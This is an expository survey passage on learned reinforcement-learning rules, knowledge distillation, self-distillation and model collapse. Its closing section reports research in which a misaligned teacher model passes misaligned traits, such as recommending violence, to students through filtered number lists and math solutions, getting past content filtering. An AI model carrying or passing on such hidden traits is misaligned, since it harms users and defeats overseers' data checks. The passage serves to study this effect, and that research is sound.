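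Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reran the discovery process itself, with random neural networks in place of human-made games. Each artificial game has a state of 32 numbers and four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent agrees with a randomly generated strategy, and half on a random score for the next state. Gaspard selected 16 of these games and trained a new meta-network on them for 225 million agent steps, less than one percent of the experience behind Disco57. He then trained five new agents per rule on each of six human-designed games:

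| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Comparing the first two columns directly tests improver gain. Both rules trained fresh agents of the same design with the same amount of experience, and they differ only in that GREMLIN went through the discovery process. GREMLIN did better than the untrained rule on all six games, as well as on its 16 training games and four further artificial ones. However, a random rule is easy to beat, and DQN did better than GREMLIN on every game in the table. Individual agents also varied a lot around the averages. On Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's agents came close to DQN's average, but the other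 two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

In this table, Disco103 has a higher average than DQN on only two of the six games. Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps on the game's memory instead of its images, whereas the original Atari evaluation trained large image networks for 200 million steps. The results suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered, but they don't refute the published scores.

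Every environment in the original discovery set had a single learning agent. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In one short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when they put the trained agent back with its untrained partner, the score was slightly lower than before training. Either the gain came from the partner's learning, or the two had developed habits that worked only together. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, averaged 18.5 with their own partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, so their habits seem less rigid. Luo and Li call their findings laws, but the evidence comes from only a handful of simulated tasks.

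### What people still decided

Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods, which improve with data and computation, may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future. In DiscoRL, the machine found the rule within a framework that people designed. People chose the five outputs, the inputs to the meta-network, the KL loss and the formula for the action value. They also chose the optimizer that trains the meta-network, the environments and the rewards. The discovered rule trains agents but is not used to train the next meta-network, so DiscoRL is not recursive in the way that the ten-day experiment with learned optimizers was.

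The form of the rule had to be broad enough to include rules nobody had thought of, yet smooth enough for small gradient steps to lead from a random rule to a good one. A commentary in *Nature* credits much of DiscoRL's success to this balance, but points out that the same choice excludes radically different ideas about reinforcement learning. For example, the meta-network works from recordings of play and cannot run a simulation, so no setting of its weights would make it search through possible moves before choosing a target. People would have to redesign the system to allow that. Meta-gradients are also better at finding ideas that help a little from the first small change, so they can miss good ideas that are useless until complete.

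Part of the difficulty of reinforcement learning also lies outside the update rule. A game supplies a score, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people want. A better rule would only pursue a badly chosen reward more effectively. (Doubts about whether such a process could keep innovating indefinitely are a separate matter.)

### Evolution, language models and readable formulas

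Meta-gradients are one of several ways to search for a learning rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main alternatives on the same problems, including the 2020 and 2022 rules and OPEN, a learned optimizer built for reinforcement learning. For most of these problems, the baseline was a neural network trained by evolution strategies. The researchers then distilled each network into a new one of the same or half the width, or into a symbolic formula. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose algorithms as code and revise them based on their scores.

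| Method | Extra game experience | Readable result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network directly | a lot | no | the only method that made good use of many inputs |
| Distil into a network of the same size | none | no | often a small gain on unfamiliar tasks |
| Distil into a formula | none | partly | failed with more than a few inputs |
| Language model proposals | little | yes | good on unfamiliar tasks, if given a good starting algorithm |

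The language model's versions of the 2022 rule scored worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which people had already refined to work in many settings. The model failed badly at improving the feed-forward version of OPEN, which has many more inputs, and many of its proposals crashed. Its best proposal for the recurrent version was nearly identical to Adam and was given a learning rate tuned for each test environment, an advantage the neural networks lacked.

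Distilling a learned rule into a formula would be attractive for DiscoRL, since people could then read what the machine had found. The comparison makes that look unlikely to work. Goldie and colleagues did not even attempt it for the recurrent rules, because 20 steps of the 2020 rule's 19 inputs would already give the formula 380 variables. Disco103's predictions alone have 600 dimensions. (All the findings rest on one training run per learned rule, as is usual in this field because of the cost.)

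Language models have improved a lot since o3-mini. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, used one to evolve the source code of three standard algorithms. The system first edits one component at a time, such as the loss for the value estimate, and later allows changes to several at once. Short training runs eliminate most candidates, and only five finalists get full training runs with three seeds each. The winner scored higher than the starting code on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40 percent for SAC, 84 percent for PPO and 32 percent for DQN. (SAC is a standard algorithm for continuous control.)

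The gains depend heavily on the starting code. When Li and colleagues repeated the SAC search on nine movement tasks, starting from well-tuned open-source programs, the median gain fell to 2.6 percent. With three seeds, a gain that small could be luck. In one task, a simulated cheetah scored 302 with the team's own SAC and 647 with the evolved version, but an existing open-source version already scored 713. Much of the headline improvement therefore only caught up with what human programmers had already achieved.

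But the results are programs that people can read, which helped in one case. The first search on Ant, a four-legged robot, gained only 1.4 percent. When the researchers read the winning code, they found that three components had not changed and that the code still used the plain squared-error loss that almost every other winner had replaced. They concluded that the search had stalled and restarted it from a better program, and the second search gained 27 percent.

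## Distillation from a stronger teacher to a student

Unlike DiscoRL's meta-network, the teacher in ordinary distillation can do the task itself, usually better than the student. Training changes only the student's weights, while the teacher, the loss and the choice of examples stay fixed.

### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

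$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a dog the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car":

| Temperature | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 |

The teacher's probabilities are called soft targets, and ordinary labels are called hard targets. The student can learn from the wolf probability, as from the lynx probability in the earlier example, what this particular animal resembles. A poodle would presumably get a lower wolf probability. Raising the temperature gives this information more weight in the loss. Together, the two wrong classes get about an eighth of the probability at temperature 1 and almost half at temperature 4.

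The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. If the true labels $y$ are available, the loss combines both kinds of target:

$$L = \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the temperature in brackets. CE is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small $\alpha$.

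The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of the soft-target gradient as the temperature rises. Without it, the gradient on the student's logit $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. A higher temperature shrinks this gradient both by increasing the divisor and by pushing both sets of probabilities towards uniform, and so towards each other. For a student whose three logits are all 0, the gradient on the dog logit is −0.54 at temperature 1 and −0.049 at temperature 4. Multiplying the second figure by $T^2 = 16$ gives −0.78, the same order of magnitude as the first.

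On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets at temperature 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors had none of the large one's protections against overfitting. More surprisingly, a student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, once its general tendency to answer "3" was raised by an amount tuned on that same test set. It must have learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

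A speech recognition test gave a fairer comparison, because the student had the same size and training data as the baseline. The baseline, a single model, classified 58.9 percent of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten such models reached 61.1 percent. The student, trained on the ensemble's soft targets, reached 60.8 percent.

### Why soft targets help

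The speech result needs an explanation, because the student had no more capacity than a single model and was trained on no new speech. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer one based on the fact that most pictures contain several clues to what they show.

Wheels, windows or headlights alone are enough to identify a car. A network in training tends to learn only one of these features, depending on its random starting weights. That feature is enough to classify most of the training pictures, and once the network classifies those correctly, they barely affect the gradient. Too few pictures remain to teach it a second feature, so it memorises them. In the paper's simplest example, the network reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures and 90 percent on new ones.

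Networks with different starting weights learn different features, so an ensemble of them covers nearly all the features. If a car's headlights look like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability, because some of its members recognise cats by their eyes. A student that recognises cats only by their ears would give "cat" almost no probability. To match the ensemble's output, it has to learn to recognise eyes as well, which it would not have learned from the label "car" alone.

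Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens in a simple two-layer network trained on artificial data with several clues per class. They also tested real networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For one architecture, a single network scored 76.4 percent, an ensemble of ten 81.1 percent and a distilled student 79.0 percent. An ensemble of ten distilled students scored 80.4 percent, no better than the original ensemble, which fits the idea that each student had already learned most of the clues. In the proof, the student keeps almost all of the ensemble's advantage, but the real students kept only 40 to 84 percent of it, depending on the architecture.

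### Students that disagree with their teachers

A student can benefit from a teacher without closely copying it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish generalisation (the student's accuracy on new examples) from fidelity (how closely its predictions match the teacher's). Student and teacher gave the same answer for over 99 percent of test images on a simple digit task, but on CIFAR-100 agreement stayed below 80 percent, even though both networks had the same design.

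A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights, but gradient descent doesn't find those weights. In a test with a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of 37.5 percent teacher weights and 62.5 percent random ones, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent, but a blend with 25 percent teacher weights was not enough.

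They also found that students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the teacher and student both being right about the same images. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's account, because if every large ensemble learns roughly the same clues, students of different ensembles should end up alike.

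Students with lower fidelity, meaning their predictions match the teacher's less closely, are sometimes more accurate. This was the case when teacher and student had the same architecture, and some students outperformed the teacher, but when the teacher was an ensemble, students with higher fidelity were slightly more accurate. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's fidelity and its performance.

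### Training on the teacher's text

The simplest way to distil a language model is to have the teacher answer many prompts and fine-tune the student on the answers. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works even if the teacher's developer keeps the weights secret.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in January 2025 to transfer the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to other models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and for the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company added fine-tuning on readable examples and further reinforcement learning.

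DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on R1's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 samples. The students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 69.7 percent on AIME 2024. Those with 32 and 70 billion beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepSeek also reported that distillation worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward strategies the model already produces, and a small model rarely produces the best ones.

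Training on the teacher's text works less well for long answers, because the student is trained to continue text that the teacher wrote but in use has to continue its own. If the student has a 1 percent chance at each token of making a mistake that the teacher would never make, the chance that it has made none after 500 tokens is below 1 percent. By then it is almost certainly continuing a kind of text that its training never covered, which makes further mistakes more likely.

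### Scoring text that the student writes

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher computes the probability of each token given the text before it, and the student trains to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested this in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), using students with 77 to 800 million weights and a teacher with about 3 billion. The students improved about twice as much as with the usual methods on summarisation and arithmetic, and 1.7 times as much on translation. All the students had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback would be of little use if their answers were incoherent.

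The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, averages over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, over the student's. Suppose the next word of a solution can begin either of two good methods, to which the teacher gives 0.495 each, or a useless one, to which it gives 0.01. A student too small to match this exactly might spread its probability evenly or put nearly all of it on one good method:

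| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the first student, which uses both good methods but picks the useless one a third of the time. In a language model, such errors appear as invented facts and poor text. Reverse KL favours the second student, which rarely goes wrong but has almost stopped using one of the two good methods, so its answers are less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

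### Costs compared with reinforcement learning

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a simple version with reverse KL. For each token the student writes, the reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and 0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6.

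Reinforcement learning on final answers gives much coarser feedback than distillation. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of answers to a question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, every token in a correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58, including the tokens before the mistake.

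Scoring each token can show where a student's reasoning went wrong. In one example, a student model with 4 billion parameters treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for them melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

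In the main experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60 percent. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent. The company estimates that the same gain from more fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher's answers did not already exist. It did not run that fine-tuning, but extrapolated the trend from 400,000 prompts to about 2 million.

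The comparison with reinforcement learning comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), whose developers ran both methods from the same starting model:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 42.8% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

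The report adds that only distillation increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, and takes this as a sign that distillation widens what the student can do. The share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025. This is thin evidence, because each contest has 30 problems and each gain amounts to one problem.

These figures also exclude the computation used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same starting model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. It nearly matched the teacher even when it practiced on a single mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for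 a strategy that works, and distillation skips that search. But the copy had a teacher only because the reinforcement learning run had already taken place.

Distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses during fine-tuning. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its internal documents and general chat, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79 percent. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 percent without losing the new knowledge.

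### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

Developers can also distil during pretraining, by giving the student a teacher's next-token probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when this helps, using students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They scored each model by its loss at predicting ordinary web text.

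"Distillation Scaling Laws" (Busbridge et al., 2025) reports that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only if the student's training stays below a certain amount of data or computation. This limit is higher for larger students, and beyond it ordinary training does just as well. A developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student does better to spend all the computation on training the student directly.

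A better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their runs has two parts:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}} \left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1} \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap that measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The gap shrinks as the student gets more weights and training tokens. As the teacher improves, its own loss falls, but the gap grows because the teacher becomes harder to imitate. To take invented numbers, teachers with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 might leave gaps of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45. The students would then have losses of 2.70, 2.55 and 2.65, so the middle teacher would produce the best student.

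The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as hard for the student to learn from as a large one. In on-policy distillation, a teacher with higher scores may also be of little help if it reasons very differently from the student or offers nothing beyond what the student's training already covered.

### Whether students surpass their teachers

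A student that matched its teacher perfectly could only equal it, so a student that does better must owe its advantage to something other than imitation. In the formula above, the gap is always positive, which would rule out such students. Yet in some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, which included students larger than their teachers, the student ended with the lower loss. Stanton and colleagues saw the same with identical image classifiers. (Self-distillation over several generations tries to accumulate gains of this kind.)

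In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights outperformed its 8-billion-weight teacher on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The teacher solved 64.5 percent of the puzzles. With plain on-policy distillation, the student's performance collapsed partway through training and then recovered, but stayed below the teacher's. A modified method took the student past the teacher. The same method raised a 1.7-billion-weight student from 10 to over 41 percent on AIME 2024 in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25 percent in the same number of updates.

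The teacher in the puzzle experiment had trained on the task for only 105 steps of reinforcement learning, so it was probably far from the best an 8-billion-weight model could do. Overtaking it on one family of puzzles does not make the student more capable in general. So far, students have surpassed their teachers by small margins or on narrow tasks, while the large gains have come from teachers that were already better than their students. Distillation can pass those gains to many smaller models at a fraction of the original cost, but a developer whose best model has no stronger teacher needs another source of better training targets.

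## Repeated training on a model's own outputs

A developer with no stronger teacher can still use a model to teach a copy of itself. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that the copy often does better than its teacher, even though it has the same capacity and learns from the same examples.

### Students identical to their teachers

Furlanello and colleagues first trained an image classifier on the true labels. They then took a new network with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and trained it on the same images to match the first network's probabilities, without the true labels. That student became the teacher of the next one. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of convolutional network:

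| Network | Teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 17.61% | 17.22% | 16.59% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.62% | 16.44% | 16.72% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.26% | 16.30% | 15.50% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.13% | 16.13% | not trained |

Every student beat the original teacher, and Furlanello and colleagues report that the gains level off after a few generations. The table is too noisy to show the leveling off clearly. The smallest teacher had another first-generation student, which differed only in its random seed and had an error of 16.95 percent. The two students' errors differ by 0.66 points, more than the gain in either later generation. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

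To test how much of the gain comes from the class similarities in soft targets, Furlanello and colleagues kept each image's highest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. The students still improved on their teachers, by 0.26 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 points for students trained on the unshuffled probabilities. Class similarities therefore seem to account for much of the gain, but not all of it. (Allen-Zhu and Li would add that the student combines its teacher's clues with its own.)

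### Each round as added regularisation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gains as extra regularisation. Regularisation is anything in training that favours simpler solutions, usually to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. They analyse curve fitting with a penalty on complicated curves. The fitted curve is a sum of patterns, and each pattern keeps only a fraction of the size it had in the labels:

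$$\text{fraction kept in one fit} = \frac{d}{d + c}$$

Here $c$ is the weight of the penalty and $d$ is the pattern's strength, which is higher for patterns that the penalty treats as simple. Self-distillation uses the fitted values as labels for the next fit, so these fractions multiply across successive fits.

With a fixed penalty of 1, a pattern of strength 9 keeps 0.9 of its size in each fit, and a pattern of strength 1 keeps 0.5. After three fits, 0.729 of the strong pattern is left and 0.125 of the weak one. Suppose the labels contain 10 units of the strong pattern, which is real, and 4 units of the weak one, which may be real or may be noise:

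| Fits | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Squared error if the weak pattern is noise | Squared error if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 19.6 |

If the weak pattern is noise, the second fit helps a little, but the third hurts because the strong pattern has by then shrunk too much. If the weak pattern is real, every additional fit makes the result worse.

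A single fit with a larger penalty cannot separate the patterns as sharply. The strong pattern is nine times as strong as the weak one, so the fraction kept of the strong pattern stays below nine times the fraction kept of the weak one at any penalty. Each repeated fit at a penalty of 1 multiplies the ratio of the fractions kept by 1.8, so the ratio passes nine at the fourth fit.

The fixed penalty is a simplification of the full analysis, in which the user sets how much training error to tolerate and each round uses the penalty that just meets this tolerance. The labels shrink from round to round until a curve that is zero everywhere fits them within the tolerance, and every fit from then on returns zero. In an example with eleven noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits.

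Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy first rose and then declined, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, which also fits the theory, since stronger regularisation makes a model match its labels less closely. Strictly, the theory applies only to curve fitting with a squared loss, but the same rise and fall appeared with the standard classification loss. Tian and colleagues saw a similar decline after two or three generations. Born-Again Networks stopped at the third generation, which may have been too early to see a decline.

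On this account, self-distillation makes better use of the original labels but adds no information to them. That would explain why it can beat ordinary training but cannot improve a model indefinitely.

### The best number of rounds

The best number of rounds depends on how much of the first model's error comes from noise. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows this for linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the latest model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model fits those labels exactly. There are too few examples to determine the new model's weights in every direction, and the fit sets the undetermined part to zero. Each round therefore removes some of the signal and some of the noise that the previous model had learned.

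The signal survives longer if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs in that direction, with a variance of 1 in all others. Let $r^2$ be the size of the signal, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the first labels, and $\tau$ the number of features per example minus one. Each fit keeps a fraction $k = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal. After $t$ rounds, the error on new inputs is $B_t + V_t$, where

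$$B_t = s r^2 \big(1 - k^{t+1}\big)^2, \qquad V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{\tau r^2}{s}\, k^{2t+2}$$

and $V_0 = \sigma^2/\tau + \tau r^2 k^2/s$. The first term, $B_t$, measures forgotten signal and grows with each round. The second, $V_t$, is random error. It comes partly from the first labels and partly from the chance selection of inputs in each round, and it dies away over time. With two features per example, $s = 25$ and both $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$ equal to 1, the formulas give:

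| Round | Forgotten signal | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |

The total error follows a U shape, with its minimum at the second round. With endless rounds, it would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The U shape appears only if the signal's direction stands out from the others. If $s$ is 1, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, so either every round lowers the error or every round raises it.

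Wu and colleagues propose a stopping rule that finds the round with the lowest error without separate test data. The rule estimates the error of each round's model from the original noisy examples, and the user keeps the model with the lowest estimate. The raw errors on those examples would be misleading because the first model has already fitted their noise, so the rule adds a correction for how closely that model fitted them. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate, up to a constant that is the same for every round, as the number of examples and features grows.

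They also tested a deep network on CIFAR-10. The first model trained on 10,000 images, 40 percent of which had corrupted labels, and each later model trained from scratch on new images that the previous one had labelled. The test error fell from 47.7 to 43.6 percent after two rounds, then rose to 45.0 percent. With 80 percent of the labels corrupted, the error fell in every round, since there was much more noise to remove. These labels are unusually bad, and someone with clean data would have much less to gain.

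In all these methods, the mathematics of the fit determines which directions survive, whereas Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, choose the directions deliberately in language models. They use a small set of labelled answers to find the directions in a model's internal activations that most affect whether it answers correctly. While the model generates its own training text, they remove everything outside those directions from some of its attention layers. They then fine-tune the unmodified model on this text without checking whether its answers are correct. They report gains of up to 16.3 percent over the starting models in coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The labelled answers make up less than 5 percent of the training data in each field, but they still bring in information from outside the model.

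### Model collapse

In the experiments with classifiers, the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. A language model usually trains on text sampled from its teacher, and sampling adds error. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when such errors accumulate over generations of models. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with very little variety.

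Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in the training data. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the next model learns only from a sample without the word and copies its frequencies exactly, it will never produce the word, and no later generation can recover it. Even perfect learning wouldn't prevent this sampling error. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training procedure may have biases.

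They also prove that collapse occurs with a normal distribution. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's distribution. The variance estimates are right on average, yet the variance goes to zero with probability 1 because the errors multiply. If the variance grows by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends up at 0.75 of its original value. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves in about 70 generations, and with 10,000 samples, in about 7,000.

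The main test with language models used Meta's small OPT-125m model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered its average perplexity from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Each later generation trained on the previous one's output. Without any original data, performance got worse, though the models still learned part of the task. When each round included 10 percent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

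The models generated text by beam search, which favors likely continuations and leaves out rare ones, so collapse probably looked worse than it would have with ordinary sampling. The run that kept some original data also trained for twice as many passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that data.

### Keeping the real data

Shumailov's main scenario replaces the data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that people don't normally discard old data. They compared replacing data with accumulating it, where each generation's outputs are added to a pool that still contains the real data.

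In linear regression, if new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the tenth generation's outputs make up a tenth of the pool and add a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total after ten generations is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots + \tfrac1{100} \approx 1.55$ times the original error, and it never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

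By 2026, researchers broadly agreed about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic (model-generated) data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on recursion but also on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows that, in theory, generations of networks without nonlinear layers can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

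Researchers disagree more about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image-generation methods drifted further from the original distribution each round when only 10 percent of the data was fresh and real.

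Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error much higher than the same amount of natural data would give. In the regression example, the accumulated pool is ten times as large as the original dataset and gives 1.55 times the original error, while ten times as much real data would have reduced the error to about a tenth. This counts as collapse only under the second definition. The proof about small fractions of synthetic data is compatible with both definitions, since an error can stay bounded and still stop falling.

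Developers who train a model on its own outputs can avoid the worst case, because they know which data are synthetic and can keep the originals. People who collect text from the web often can't tell which of it is synthetic. Keeping the originals only limits the damage, though. To improve the model, the new data must contain something the old data lacked, for example because a verifier has removed the wrong answers. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites results in which good enough verification also mitigates collapse.

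### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can miss some of what a student learns from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that were numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

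Harmful traits also passed to students. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on the outputs of a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from those outputs. The student still gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, to about 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. In another test, the trait passed to the student through the teacher's written solutions to mathematics problems, even after they had removed solutions that were wrong or visibly misaligned.

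The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the effect depends on the weights the two models share, not on a hidden message in the numbers that any reader could decode. In a simpler test, the teacher was a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those three outputs, on images of random noise, and then recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, while students with different starting weights did not.

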